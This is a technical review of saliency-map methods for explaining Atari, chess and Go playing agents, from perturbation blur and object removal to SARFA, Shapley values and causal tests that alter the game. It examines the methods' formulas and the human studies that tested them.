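The videos show the actor's score in blue and the critic's in red. In a notebook with the same title as the paper, Greydanus (2017) multiplies the actor's map by 200 and the critic's by 100 before adding them to the frame. A region can therefore look more blue than red even if it is no more important to the actor than to the critic.

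The agent's memory also affects what the maps can show. The tutorial *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from the software toolkit xaitk-saliency, applies the method to the original Breakout agent. For each blurred frame, its code starts the network from the LSTM state that the unaltered earlier frames produced. The score therefore measures only what the newest frame adds to the information already in the network's memory.

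### Large scores without a change in policy

The actor's score can be high when the policy hasn't changed. The network turns its logits $z$ into action probabilities with the softmax function,

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit doesn't change the policy, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by $e^c$. Suppose a game has six actions and blurring one region raises all six logits by 1. The policy stays the same, but the region scores $\tfrac12 \times 6 \times 1^2 = 3$. Blurring a second region raises only one logit, by 2. This region gets a lower score, $\tfrac12 \times 2^2 = 2$, even though blurring it can change the agent's preferred action. For example, if the logits are 3, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the second one rises to 4, the probability of the first action falls from 0.64 to 0.26 and that of the second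 rises from 0.23 to 0.69.

The score can be split to show where this comes from. If $d_a$ is the change in the logit of action $a$ and $\bar d$ the average change over all $n$ actions, then

$$\tfrac12\sum_a d_a^2=\tfrac12\,n\,\bar d^{\,2}+\tfrac12\sum_a (d_a-\bar d)^2 .$$

The first term has no effect on the policy. Without it, the two regions would score 0 and 1.67, which is the right order. But the remaining term still gives actions the agent would hardly ever take the same weight as the others. If the logit of one such action falls from −8 to −12 while the other five stay near 0, the corrected score is 6.7, although the probabilities barely change. Later methods score only changes relevant to the chosen action.

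We can't tell from the arithmetic how often this distorts real maps. But adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the policy, so training doesn't directly keep such shifts small.

The score also depends on how much the blur changes the picture. If $\delta$ is the change in the pixels and $J$ the matrix of gradients of the logits, then for small changes the score is approximately $\tfrac12\lVert J\delta\rVert^2$. Greydanus and colleagues similarly argue that their maps are easier to read than gradient maps because the maps measure the network's response to a meaningful change instead of an arbitrary one. But a bright object on a dark background changes more under the blur than a faint one, so it can score higher even if the network is equally sensitive to both.

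### Removing whole objects

A blur of fixed size ignores where objects begin and end. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, instead remove one object at a time. They find the objects by template matching, which slides a small picture of each object over the screen and looks for places where it fits. They then cover an object with the background colour to get a new state $s_o$ and compute

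$$w = Q(s,a)-Q(s_o,a),$$

where $a$ is the action the agent chose in the original state $s$. A positive $w$ means that the estimated return is higher with the object present, and they call such an object "good". A negative $w$ marks a "bad" object, such as a ghost whose removal raises the estimate.

This method keeps the sign, which is useful information that the squared scores discard, and its results refer to things a player would recognise. It also takes little computation. Iyer and colleagues count two runs per object, although the value of the intact screen only has to be computed once. But someone has to supply the templates, so the method can't reveal that an agent relies on something nobody listed as an object.

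However, a large $w$ does not always explain the agent's choice of action. If removing a cherry lowers the estimate for going right from 10 to 7 and the estimate for going left from 9 to 6, the cherry gets a $w$ of 3, but the agent goes right either way.

### Strategies read from the maps

Greydanus and colleagues first examined agents that played Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout well above human level. They watched three episodes of 2,000 frames and noted what stood out.

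The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. The maps showed that as the ball approached, the agent's outputs depended on little besides its own paddle, and hardly at all on the ball. After the winning shot, they depended almost entirely on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the ball and the opponent move deterministically, and that it had overfitted to this opponent. Before seeing the maps, they had thought from ordinary video that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

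The agent may have overfitted, but the maps don't establish it. Because only the newest frame is blurred, an agent that tracks the ball carefully through its memory could produce the same map as one that has memorised a sequence of moves. The two agents would behave differently if the ball changed direction unexpectedly or the opponent played in a new way, so either change would be a better test of overfitting.

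In Space Invaders, the player shoots at rows of aliens from a ship at the bottom of the screen. Ordinary video didn't make clear whether the agent aimed at individual aliens or fired at dense groups. In the maps, the actor's score rose at one alien before the shot, and the critic's score rose there later, when a reward was close. This pattern is consistent with aiming at individual aliens. Both maps also often highlighted the area above the ship, which Greydanus and colleagues think may help the agent judge whether it is protected or has a clear shot.

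In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and destroys many bricks quickly. Greydanus and colleagues expected the location of the future tunnel to matter from early in the game. Instead, the critic's map showed little activity until, 20 frames later, the far left of the wall lit up and stayed bright for the next 70 frames. They describe this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. The switch may look more abrupt than it is because the score squares the size of an effect, so doubling the effect quadruples the score. A simpler reading is that the agent has no separate mode for digging, and the critic responds to a gap in the wall because gaps usually come before points. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested hypotheses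 drawn from such maps and concluded that the maps are better suited to exploration than to explanation.

### Agents in training and agents that play badly

Greydanus and colleagues also saved copies of the agents every ten million frames of training and compared their maps on the same scenes. The early maps were unfocused. In Breakout, the actor's map later concentrated on the ball and the paddle, while the critic's map came to include the upper left corner, where the tunnel would be. Half-trained Space Invaders agents depended mostly on the shield in front of the ship, and Greydanus and colleagues infer that these agents were firing upwards without aiming. Fully trained agents responded to individual targets, including the valuable ship at the top of the screen. The Pong agents' maps changed only slightly during training.

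In three other games, the trained agents had not reached human level, and Greydanus and colleagues used the maps to look for causes. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Several partly trained agents responded to the corridors they had already cleared, apparently as a substitute for tracking their own position, but not to the ghosts or the Pac-Man figure itself. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that an agent caught by a ghost received a reward of zero rather than a penalty, so it lost only the points it could have gone on to earn. This is one of the more useful results in the paper because anyone can verify that the game has no such penalty. It is less certain that the missing penalty explains the poor play, which they could have tested by adding one and training the agent again.

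In Frostbite, where the player leaps between ice floes, the agent responded to the goal at the top of the screen rather than the floe it had to reach next. In Enduro, a racing game, it responded to the distant mountains rather than the car in front. Greydanus and colleagues think these distractions kept the agents from improving. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since an agent that hasn't learned to avoid cars has no use for their positions.

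### Hint pixels

These readings all have the same weakness: nobody knew beforehand what the agents relied on. Greydanus and colleagues therefore built agents with a known flaw:

1. Take a strong agent as an expert and find the action it considers most probable in each frame.
2. Encode that action in a few "hint pixels" at the top of the frame.
3. Train a new agent to predict the expert's policy from these frames. It can succeed by reading the hint and ignoring the game.
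4. Train a control agent in the same way, but fill its hint pixels with random values, so that it has to use the game itself.

Greydanus and colleagues stopped training after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level. They could not tell the two types of agent apart by watching them play. But in all three games, the hint pixels stood out in the saliency maps only for the agents that had learned to use them.

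This is the paper's strongest evidence for the method. The control agent makes it more convincing, because its frames had hint pixels too. If the blur highlighted any bright pixels near the edge of the screen, both agents' maps would have shown them. So the method can find a known dependence, and it doesn't automatically report one where training gave the agent no reason to have it.

The test was also easy. The hint was small, stood apart from everything else, and changed with the action from frame to frame, so the LSTM could not simply remember it. A blur is well suited to finding such a cue. But a strategy includes where the agent finds information, what it does with it, and when. The hint-pixel test doesn't show that the method can recover the last two, so it can't confirm the accounts of luring, aiming and tunnelling.

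Pong agents can have a natural flaw that is harder to see. The built-in opponent constantly follows the ball, so an agent can infer the ball's position from the opponent's paddle. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents that scored well and whose importance maps suggested sensible reasons for their actions. When they hid the opponent but let it keep playing, an agent failed even to catch the ball. A high score and a plausible map can therefore hide a dependence that one change to the game exposes. Their agents saw four frames at a time and had no LSTM, so the result doesn't show what the earlier Pong agent relied on.

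### What the maps tell people

Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students at Oregon State University videos of an overfitted agent and a control agent playing Breakout, and asked them questions, including which agent had the more robust strategy. The students then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

| | Can't tell | Overfitted agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
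| Plain videos | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Videos with maps | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

The share of students who chose the control agent rose from 35.5 per cent (11 students) to 58.1 per cent (18). In their comments, students generally explained the switch by saying that the other agent had mostly attended to "the green dots". When asked what the overfitted agent used, 67.7 per cent chose the ball after the plain videos, and the same share chose the hint pixels after seeing the maps.

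However, everyone saw the plain videos first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the maps from that of watching the videos a second time. To separate them, half the students could have started with the maps, or a second group could have watched the plain videos twice. It seems unlikely that a second viewing alone would have drawn so much attention to the hint pixels, but we don't know how much it contributed. Even with the maps, 13 of the 31 students chose the wrong agent or couldn't decide. The maps also display this particular flaw very directly.

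Iyer and colleagues set a harder task. They showed 40 participants short clips of a Ms. Pac-Man agent, each ending just before an important move, and asked them to predict the move. Half the participants then saw three ordinary screenshots, and the other half saw the object saliency maps for the same frames. Those with the maps predicted 58.0 per cent of the moves correctly, and those with screenshots 56.5 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

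Results varied widely around these averages from clip to clip. In one clip, the agent could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some dots. Three quarters of the screenshot group expected it to go for the cherry, but 60 per cent of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down. In another clip, the screenshot group did better. The map group couldn't see what the objects were, so the study compares maps with screenshots but doesn't test how well people would do with both.

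In a separate task, all 40 participants judged whether a set of maps belonged to the clip they had just watched. They were right 61.0 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5 per cent in the first half to 65.5 per cent in the second, so unfamiliarity with the maps may have caused some of the difficulty.

### Perturbing the memory

Greydanus and colleagues also made a first attempt to measure the importance of memory, by shrinking the LSTM's stored values by 1 per cent and recording how much the policy changed. Unlike pixels, these values have no spatial arrangement, so they couldn't be blurred. The result is one number per frame, which shows when memory matters but not what it contains.

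In Pong and Breakout, the memory score was highest just before the ball hit the paddle, while Space Invaders showed no clear pattern. The agents may use memory to time their returns, but Greydanus and colleagues point out that the policy may be sensitive to any perturbation at that moment, when a small error loses a point. Comparing the memory score with the effect of slightly changing the whole frame at each step would help to distinguish these explanations.

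### Later use and measurement over training

*Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (George, 2021) used the blur to check a different kind of explanation, applying it to Atari agents with a built-in attention mechanism that assigns its own weights to parts of the screen. The xaitk-saliency tutorial repeated the finding that holes in the wall strongly affect the Breakout critic, and the suggestion that the agent digs them on purpose. This confirms that other software can reproduce the maps, but it adds no new evidence that the digging is deliberate.

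Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, evaluated blur maps numerically instead of by eye. They trained 540 agents on six Atari games with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common training method, and compared the agents' blur maps with a model's predictions of where expert human players look. The average correlation was 0.170 for untrained networks and 0.320 after training. Similarity to human gaze rose with the agents' game scores, but both increase during training, so this doesn't show that one causes the other.

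Untrained networks have learned nothing about the game, yet their maps already resemble human attention to some degree, so this resemblance should be interpreted with caution. Guo and colleagues attribute it to sensitivity to conspicuous features of the image. It would also be expected if the blur favours high-contrast objects. The same effect may partly explain the correlation of 0.924 between the maps of agents trained from different random starts. Tests that randomise a trained network's parameters examine this problem more directly.

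In a more informative experiment, Guo and colleagues varied the discount factor $\gamma$, which should change which information the agent needs. The maps changed as expected. In Breakout, agents trained with $\gamma = 0.9$ depended mainly on the ball. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, which gives distant rewards almost full weight, the maps focused on the display of remaining lives.

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) follow such changes throughout training. Their main saliency method is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), not perturbation. LRP starts from an output and distributes its value backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. They add up the shares for each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and average the totals over a fixed set of 50 inputs. They repeat the main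 Atari analyses with two gradient methods and a version of the Atari blur that measures changes in the last hidden layer instead of the logits.

In Breakout, agents trained with four algorithms first shifted their attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle. The share of attention on the bricks later rose to about 60 per cent for DQN and its variant QR-DQN, which learn action values, but stayed near 20 per cent for the actor-critic algorithms A2C and PPO. Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks to test a prediction about behaviour based on the maps. As predicted, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost most of their score, and at times during training nearly all of it, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall above it did not measurably affect any of the agents.

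The blur and the gradient methods also showed that DQN and QR-DQN depended strongly on the bricks, but they were much less precise about location than LRP. In a custom version of Pong, all three assigned more than 60 per cent of the importance to the background, whereas LRP assigned more to the objects. The blur's width probably explains part of its result. A mask centred five pixels from the ball still has a value of 0.61 at the ball, so background around a small object can receive a high score. A map that concentrates on objects isn't necessarily more faithful to the network, although Beylier and colleagues cite LRP's sharper focus as a reason to choose it. The brick-colour experiment is better evidence because it measures how the agent's play changes.

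## Scoring only what bears on the chosen move: chess, Go and Atari

The blur and object methods can mark part of the input as important even when it has no bearing on the agent's next action. *Explain Your Move* (Gupta, Puri and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which the chess program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6. The bishop, protected by a white knight on a4, then attacks Black's queen and a rook at the same time. White's queen, on d1, plays no part in this tactic, but removing it lowers the value of the position and of every move because White is worse off without a queen. The blur method's squared scores and the object method's difference in action value are therefore both large, and both methods mark the queen as important.

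Gupta and colleagues designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to highlight only the features that matter to the chosen action. They used it to explain moves in chess, Go and three Atari games.

### Specificity and relevance

The score is meant to have two properties. The first, specificity, means that a feature should score highly only if removing it lowers the value of the chosen action more than the values of the other actions. The queen doesn't meet this condition, but the knight does because the bishop's move depends on the knight's protection.

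The second property, relevance, excludes features that matter only because they change the values of other actions. The same team's online walk-through, *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of a black pawn on c6. Removing this pawn makes the bishop's move to b6 look worse relative to the alternatives, but only because a different bishop move, to b4, becomes better.

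Let $\hat a$ be the chosen action, $s$ the original state and $s'$ the state after the change. To measure specificity, SARFA turns the action values into shares with the softmax function and records how much the share of the chosen action drops:

$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}},\qquad \Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a).$$

The softmax deals with the white queen example. Huber and colleagues point out that each output of a value-based network combines the value of the state with the advantage of the action. The state value is the same for every action, so it cancels in the softmax like a constant added to every logit, and only the advantages affect each action's share.

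To measure relevance, SARFA leaves out the chosen action, computes the shares of the remaining actions among themselves, and compares them before and after the change:

$$P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'\neq\hat a}e^{Q(s,a')}},\qquad D=\sum_{a\neq\hat a}P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}.$$

The quantity $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they move apart. The final score combines the two measurements:

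$$K=\frac{1}{1+D},\qquad S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}.$$

$S$ is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, so it is small whenever either of them is small. A piece that affects nothing has $K=1$ and $\Delta p=0$. Its score is therefore 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has three actions with values 2, 1 and 0 and chooses the first, whose share is $e^2/(e^2+e+1)=0.665$. The table gives the scores for six possible effects of removing a piece.

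| Effect of the removal | New values | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values fall by 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The chosen action falls to 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.453 | 1 | 0.62 |
| The second action rises to 3 | 2, 3, 0 | 0.406 | 0.855 | 0.55 |
| The third action rises to 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 0.421 | 0.547 | 0.48 |
| Both alternatives rise by 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.243 | 1 | 0.39 |
| The chosen action rises to 3 | 3, 1, 0 | −0.179 | 1 | −0.43 |

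As intended, the score is 0 when the values of all actions fall together, as with the white queen, and 0.62 when only the chosen action loses value, as with the knight.

Raising the second action's value to 3 corresponds to removing the black pawn, which should score low. The chosen action's share falls from 0.665 to 0.259. Relative to each other, the two alternatives go from shares of 0.731 and 0.269 to 0.953 and 0.047, which gives $D=0.170$ and $K=0.855$. The resulting score is 0.55, not much lower than the knight's. With $K$ fixed at 1 it would have been 0.58, so the relevance term lowers the score by only 0.03.

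One reason is that the shares add up to 1. When a rival action improves, the chosen action's share falls, and $\Delta p$ rises just as it would if the chosen action had become worse. $K$ is meant to correct for this, but the second action already had most of the remaining share, so the distribution among the alternatives couldn't change much. However high the second action's value rises, $D$ stays below $\ln(1/0.731)=0.313$ and $K$ stays above 0.76. As $\Delta p$ grows towards 0.665, the score of this supposedly irrelevant change approaches 0.71, which is higher than the knight's. $K$ reduces the score more when the removal raises the value of an action that had looked poor, such as the third one.

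$K$ does not detect some changes. If all the alternatives improve by the same amount, their relative shares stay the same and $K$ remains 1. If there are only two legal actions, the single alternative always has a share of 1, so the relevance term has no effect.

Whether the black pawn should score low is also debatable. In the example, the agent would switch to the second action if the piece were removed, so the piece is part of the reason it chose the first. Such a piece can be ignored when explaining why b6 is a good square for the bishop, but not when explaining why the agent preferred b6 to b4. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* that attribution methods taken from classifiers can be used to answer questions about the chosen action, but not to explain why the agent chose it over the other candidates.

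In the last row of the table, removing a piece makes the chosen action look better, so $\Delta p$ and the score are both negative, even though Gupta and colleagues define the scores as lying between 0 and 1. A harmonic mean only makes sense for positive numbers. As $\Delta p$ approaches $-K$, the denominator approaches 0 and the score's magnitude grows without limit, and if $\Delta p$ falls below $-K$, the score becomes positive again. Setting negative drops to 0 avoids these results but hides the pieces that count against the move, such as an enemy piece that guards the target square.

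The softmax makes the score depend on the units of the action values too. If the chosen action's value falls from 2 to 1.5 while the others stay at 1 and 0, the score is 0.21. Multiplying every value by ten, so that the chosen action falls from 20 to 15 while the others stay at 10 and 0, lowers the score to 0.01, although the situation is the same. Chess programs usually give evaluations in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), so anyone who applies SARFA to one has to choose a scale first.

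### Removing a piece from the board

A chess program takes the position itself as input, so removing a piece changes the state of the game directly. The result is usually a legal position, which avoids much of the trouble with grey squares and blur. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, removed pieces other than kings one at a time from two collections of more than 500,000 positions each, taken from grandmaster-level games, and used Stockfish to evaluate the resulting positions. About 1 per cent of the piece values could not be computed, partly because some removals made the position illegal and partly because Stockfish behaved unpredictably when running on several processor cores. In one illegal case, removing a piece on g6 exposed the black king on h7 to capture by a white piece on e4, with White to move.

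Removing a piece can leave a position that is legal but unusual. Tang and colleagues found that about 1.6 per cent of their piece values were more than five times the piece's standard value, which for a knight means more than 15 pawns. Presumably the removal often allowed checkmate or another decisive attack. Gupta and colleagues mainly used Stockfish 10, which searches ahead from any position it is given and judges the outcomes with hand-written rules, so unusual positions are probably not a serious problem for it. They could be a problem for LeelaZero, a neural network agent that Gupta and colleagues also explained, because players in real games rarely lose a queen without getting anything in return.

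Removing a piece also changes which moves are legal. SARFA compares only the moves that are legal both before and after the removal. Suppose a white pawn blocks a rook, and removing the pawn gives the rook a new move that wins at once but leaves the values of all the old moves the same. The pawn then scores 0, although the program would play a different move without it.

Removing the piece that makes the chosen move also removes the move itself, so the formula gives no score for that piece. But in one of the published examples, where White sacrifices its queen to force checkmate, the map highlights the queen along with a rook and a bishop. The software must therefore use some additional rule for the moving piece.

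Gupta and colleagues acknowledge two further limitations of removing single pieces. First, a move may work because a square or a line of squares is empty, and removal can't reveal this because there is nothing to remove. They suggest adding pieces instead. Second, SARFA scores each piece separately, so it can miss pieces that back each other up, as occlusion sensitivity does with the two dogs.

Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, addresses this second limitation by removing pieces in many combinations and computing Shapley values. He first converts Stockfish's centipawn score $s$ into White's probability of winning, $1/(1+e^{-0.00368s})$, so a one-pawn advantage becomes a probability of 0.59. In one example, White has two rooks against Black's queen, and the chances are equal. Removing one rook lowers White's probability by about 0.22,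 and removing the queen raises it by about 0.50, so the two rooks' separate effects add up to less than the queen's. The Shapley values are 0.28 for each rook and −0.56 for the queen, which sum to zero.

The combinations produce more illegal positions. When one occurs, Spinnato gives the turn to the other player, and if the position is still illegal, he counts it as a draw. This lets the calculation continue, but if one side is far ahead, an artificial draw can distort the values of several pieces. As he points out, his method also has a different purpose. It divides up the evaluation of the position, whereas SARFA explains the choice of a move. In the position with the bishop on b6, the white queen would probably get a large Shapley value, which would be correct for his purpose.

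### Go and Atari

For Go, Gupta and colleagues explained a move by MiniGo, a neural network agent, by removing one stone at a time. In their example, four white stones threaten three black ones in a corner, and Black answers with a move that begins to surround the white stones. The blur method's scores, computed by removing stones, highlighted almost every stone on the board, while the object method's score highlighted only a few. SARFA highlighted the four white stones and the nearby black stones that could help capture them.

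For Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, Gupta and colleagues used the Atari agents, frames and blur from earlier work by Greydanus and colleagues, and changed only the score. SARFA highlighted smaller regions, which Gupta and colleagues describe as more precise, but they give no measurements for these games to support this.

These actor-critic agents don't compute action values, so the logits presumably took the place of $Q$. If so, the shares in SARFA's formula are the agent's action probabilities, and $\Delta p$ is the drop in the probability of the chosen action. For Stockfish, which plays the move with the highest value, the shares are only a way of comparing moves.

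### A study with chess players

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the maps are useful by asking players with Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000, roughly club level, to solve chess puzzles that each had one correct move. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of three methods. The first version of the paper reports fifteen players and ten puzzles, while the version published in 2020 reports forty players and fifteen puzzles.

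| Map shown | Solved, first version | Average time, first version | Solved, published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s | 56.67% |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 52.95 s | 72.41% |
| Score of Greydanus and colleagues | 37.48% | 60.23 s | 40.84% |
| Score of Iyer and colleagues | 59.51% | 59.75 s | 24.60% |

Players with SARFA's maps solved the most puzzles in both versions. Players with maps based on Greydanus and colleagues' score were faster but less accurate than players with no map. Gupta and colleagues observed that these maps often confused people by highlighting several pieces unrelated to the tactic.

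The figures for the object method are difficult to interpret because the paper's text contradicts its published table. The text describes the method's maps as marginally better than no map, but in the table, players with these maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players without any. The description fits the first version of the paper and was probably left over from it. The figures for SARFA and for no map are also identical to two decimals in both versions, which is surprising because the numbers of players and puzzles are different. It is therefore unclear how much new evidence the larger study added.

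With fifteen players and ten puzzles, each condition would have about 37 answers if they were divided equally. SARFA's lead of 16 percentage points over no map would then be about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With forty players and fifteen puzzles, each condition would have 150 answers, and the same lead would be about 2.9 standard errors. Even that is somewhat optimistic, because it treats answers from the same player as independent. The first version's summary also claims that SARFA reduced solving time by 31 per cent over existing approaches, but that is the saving over no map. The saving over the other two maps was only 11 to 12 per cent.

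### Agreement with experts and fidelity to the agent

Gupta and colleagues also built a set of 100 chess puzzles, each with one correct move. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces important for playing that move, and a piece counted as important if at least two experts marked it. The team's page on the collection, *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020), describes it as a record of what experts pay attention to.

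SARFA's scores agreed with the experts better than those of the two earlier methods. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.92, meaning a randomly chosen important piece scored higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one about 92 per cent of the time. Random scoring would give 0.5.

Gupta and colleagues also tested $\Delta p$ alone, $K$ alone, and four ways of combining them: the ordinary average, the geometric mean, the minimum and the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean agreed best with the experts. $K$ alone was unlikely to do well, since it gives the highest possible score to a piece that affects nothing. In the example with three actions, $\Delta p$ was always smaller than $K$, so the minimum would have ignored $K$ completely. This comparison used the same 100 puzzles as the comparison with the earlier methods, so it doesn't show that the harmonic mean would also be best on other positions.

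They then ran two more tests. In the first, they removed a random piece that the experts had considered unimportant from each puzzle, and in the second, they removed one that SARFA had scored as unimportant. The area under the curve stayed at 0.92 in both tests, so the method's average performance was stable, although the maps of individual puzzles could still have changed.

Huber and colleagues object that comparing a map with experts' choices measures whether it matches human reasoning, not whether it is faithful to the agent. If a neural network found the right move because the arrangement of pawns resembled many positions from its training games, a faithful map would highlight the pawns and disagree with experts who chose the attacking pieces. A map that highlighted the attacking pieces would agree with the experts but misrepresent how the network chose the move.

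In these puzzles the gap may be fairly small. Each puzzle has one correct move, and Stockfish finds it by calculating consequences, much as the experts do. If the move works only because a knight protects a bishop, Stockfish's evaluation depends on the knight. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an Atari agent, because nobody can mark the correct reasons for pressing "left". It also doesn't apply to an agent that plays badly, since a faithful map of a bad move should highlight the wrong pieces, and a player who used it as a hint would do worse. The study with chess players therefore tested how useful the maps are as hints from a strong program, which is worthwhile but is not a test of fidelity either.

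Chen and colleagues propose comparing maps with the agent's behaviour. For each part of the screen, they use the map to find which action that part supports most strongly. They then take a vote across the parts near the player and count how often the winning action is the one the agent takes. In their Atari experiments, perturbation methods predicted the agent's actions better than the other attribution methods they tried.

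This test needs no expert to mark the important objects, but it still depends on human judgement, because people choose the rule for which parts count towards the prediction. Chen and colleagues had noticed that distant food and ghosts in Pac-Man often received high scores, and they gave nearby objects more influence because they thought a convincing explanation should fit what people know about the game. If the network does respond to a distant ghost, the rule excludes a real influence, and a wrong prediction could come from the rule rather than the map.

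## Testing the stories told from saliency maps by changing the game

Checking a map against the agent's next action tests only a single step. Researchers mostly use maps to support claims about strategies that take many steps, for example that an agent is aiming at a tunnel. Atrey and colleagues counted how often anyone had tested such claims. They then tested three hypotheses by changing the game and observing what happened to the maps and, in one case, to the agent's play.

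### Forty-six claims and three experiments

They searched 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map: gradient maps, the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues, the object maps of Iyer and colleagues, and maps from an agent's built-in attention mechanism. Eleven of the papers used a map as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total.

| Type of map | Claims | Explained the behaviour | Backed by a further experiment |
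|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blur and similar | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 claims were based on the assumption that the agent was focusing on the marked region. Forty also included an explanation of the agent's behaviour, usually an inference from the saliency map and the gameplay about what the agent must have learned.

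Annasamy and Sycara ran two of the three experiments. They suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships. In the third, simpler experiment, Rupprecht and colleagues let a Seaquest agent play several games because they thought it hadn't learned to bring its submarine up for air. It mostly died of suffocation.

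Eight of the 46 claims come from Greydanus and colleagues, including the accounts of aiming in Space Invaders and overfitting in Pong. The survey counts all eight as untested. This is fair, because their hint-pixel experiment used agents with a built-in flaw to test the method, and did not test the claims about ordinary agents. Zahavy and colleagues suspected that a Breakout agent relied on the displayed score. They suggested training another agent without those pixels, but left the experiment for later.

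Some claims are too vague to test. Atrey and colleagues quote one about a diver in Seaquest that the agent supposedly "misunderstood as an enemy", and it is unclear what observation could disprove this. A narrower claim could be tested, for example by putting enemies where the divers were and comparing how often the agent fires.

### Changing the pixels and changing the game

Atrey and colleagues use a causal diagram to show where a saliency method interferes with the agent and its game. The simulator stores a game state, such as the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks, and a fixed function $F$ draws the screen from it:

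$$\text{game state} \;\xrightarrow{\;F\;}\; \text{pixels} \;\to\; \text{logits} \;\to\; \text{action} \;\to\; \text{next game state}.$$

Blurring or covering part of the screen changes the pixels but not the game state, so the image no longer matches the one $F$ would render from that state. Intervening on the game state produces an image that $F$ can render, but it may still be unfamiliar to the agent, because a simulator can render brick walls that the agent never encounters in play.

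They distinguish three kinds of intervention according to what changes. "Concept" here means whatever the claim is about, such as a tunnel.

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding adversarial noise |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Change | Same | Mirroring the scene |
| Fat-hand | Change | Change | Change | Moving the player somewhere else |

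In research on causation, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that unintentionally changes more than the one thing under study. Most saliency methods produce distortions, although removing a whole object could fall into either of the other two categories.

The last two categories depend on the concept. Mirroring a brick wall preserves "there is a tunnel" but not "there is a tunnel on the left". An experimenter who has the first concept in mind will call the change semantics-preserving, but if the agent has learned only the second, the change removes the concept it relies on.

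To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend writing them in a fixed form:

> {concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

They argue that if the agent has learned R, X should stay about equally salient under changes that preserve its meaning. They measure this by averaging the saliency map over a box around the object, before and after the change. The experiments used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the game state directly. They trained actor-critic agents without an LSTM on Breakout and Amidar, and made gradient, blur and object maps of the same altered states.

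### A tunnel in a different place

The first hypothesis was the popular one about Breakout, which the blur maps had encouraged. In the fixed form, the hypothesis is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it.

Atrey and colleagues took a frame in which the tunnel stood out on the saliency map and shifted the bricks sideways. Shifting them left made the tunnel less salient, and shifting them right made it more salient. The paddle was on the right, so its distance from the tunnel might have explained this. To check, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. Mirroring the bricks, with or without the ball and paddle, changed the map too.

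They conclude that the high saliency depended on the tunnel's location, not just its presence. Differences in contrast probably don't explain this, because blurring the same group of bricks changes the pixels by about the same amount wherever the group is. But the evidence is figures without statistics, so it doesn't show how large the effect is or whether it occurs in other agents.

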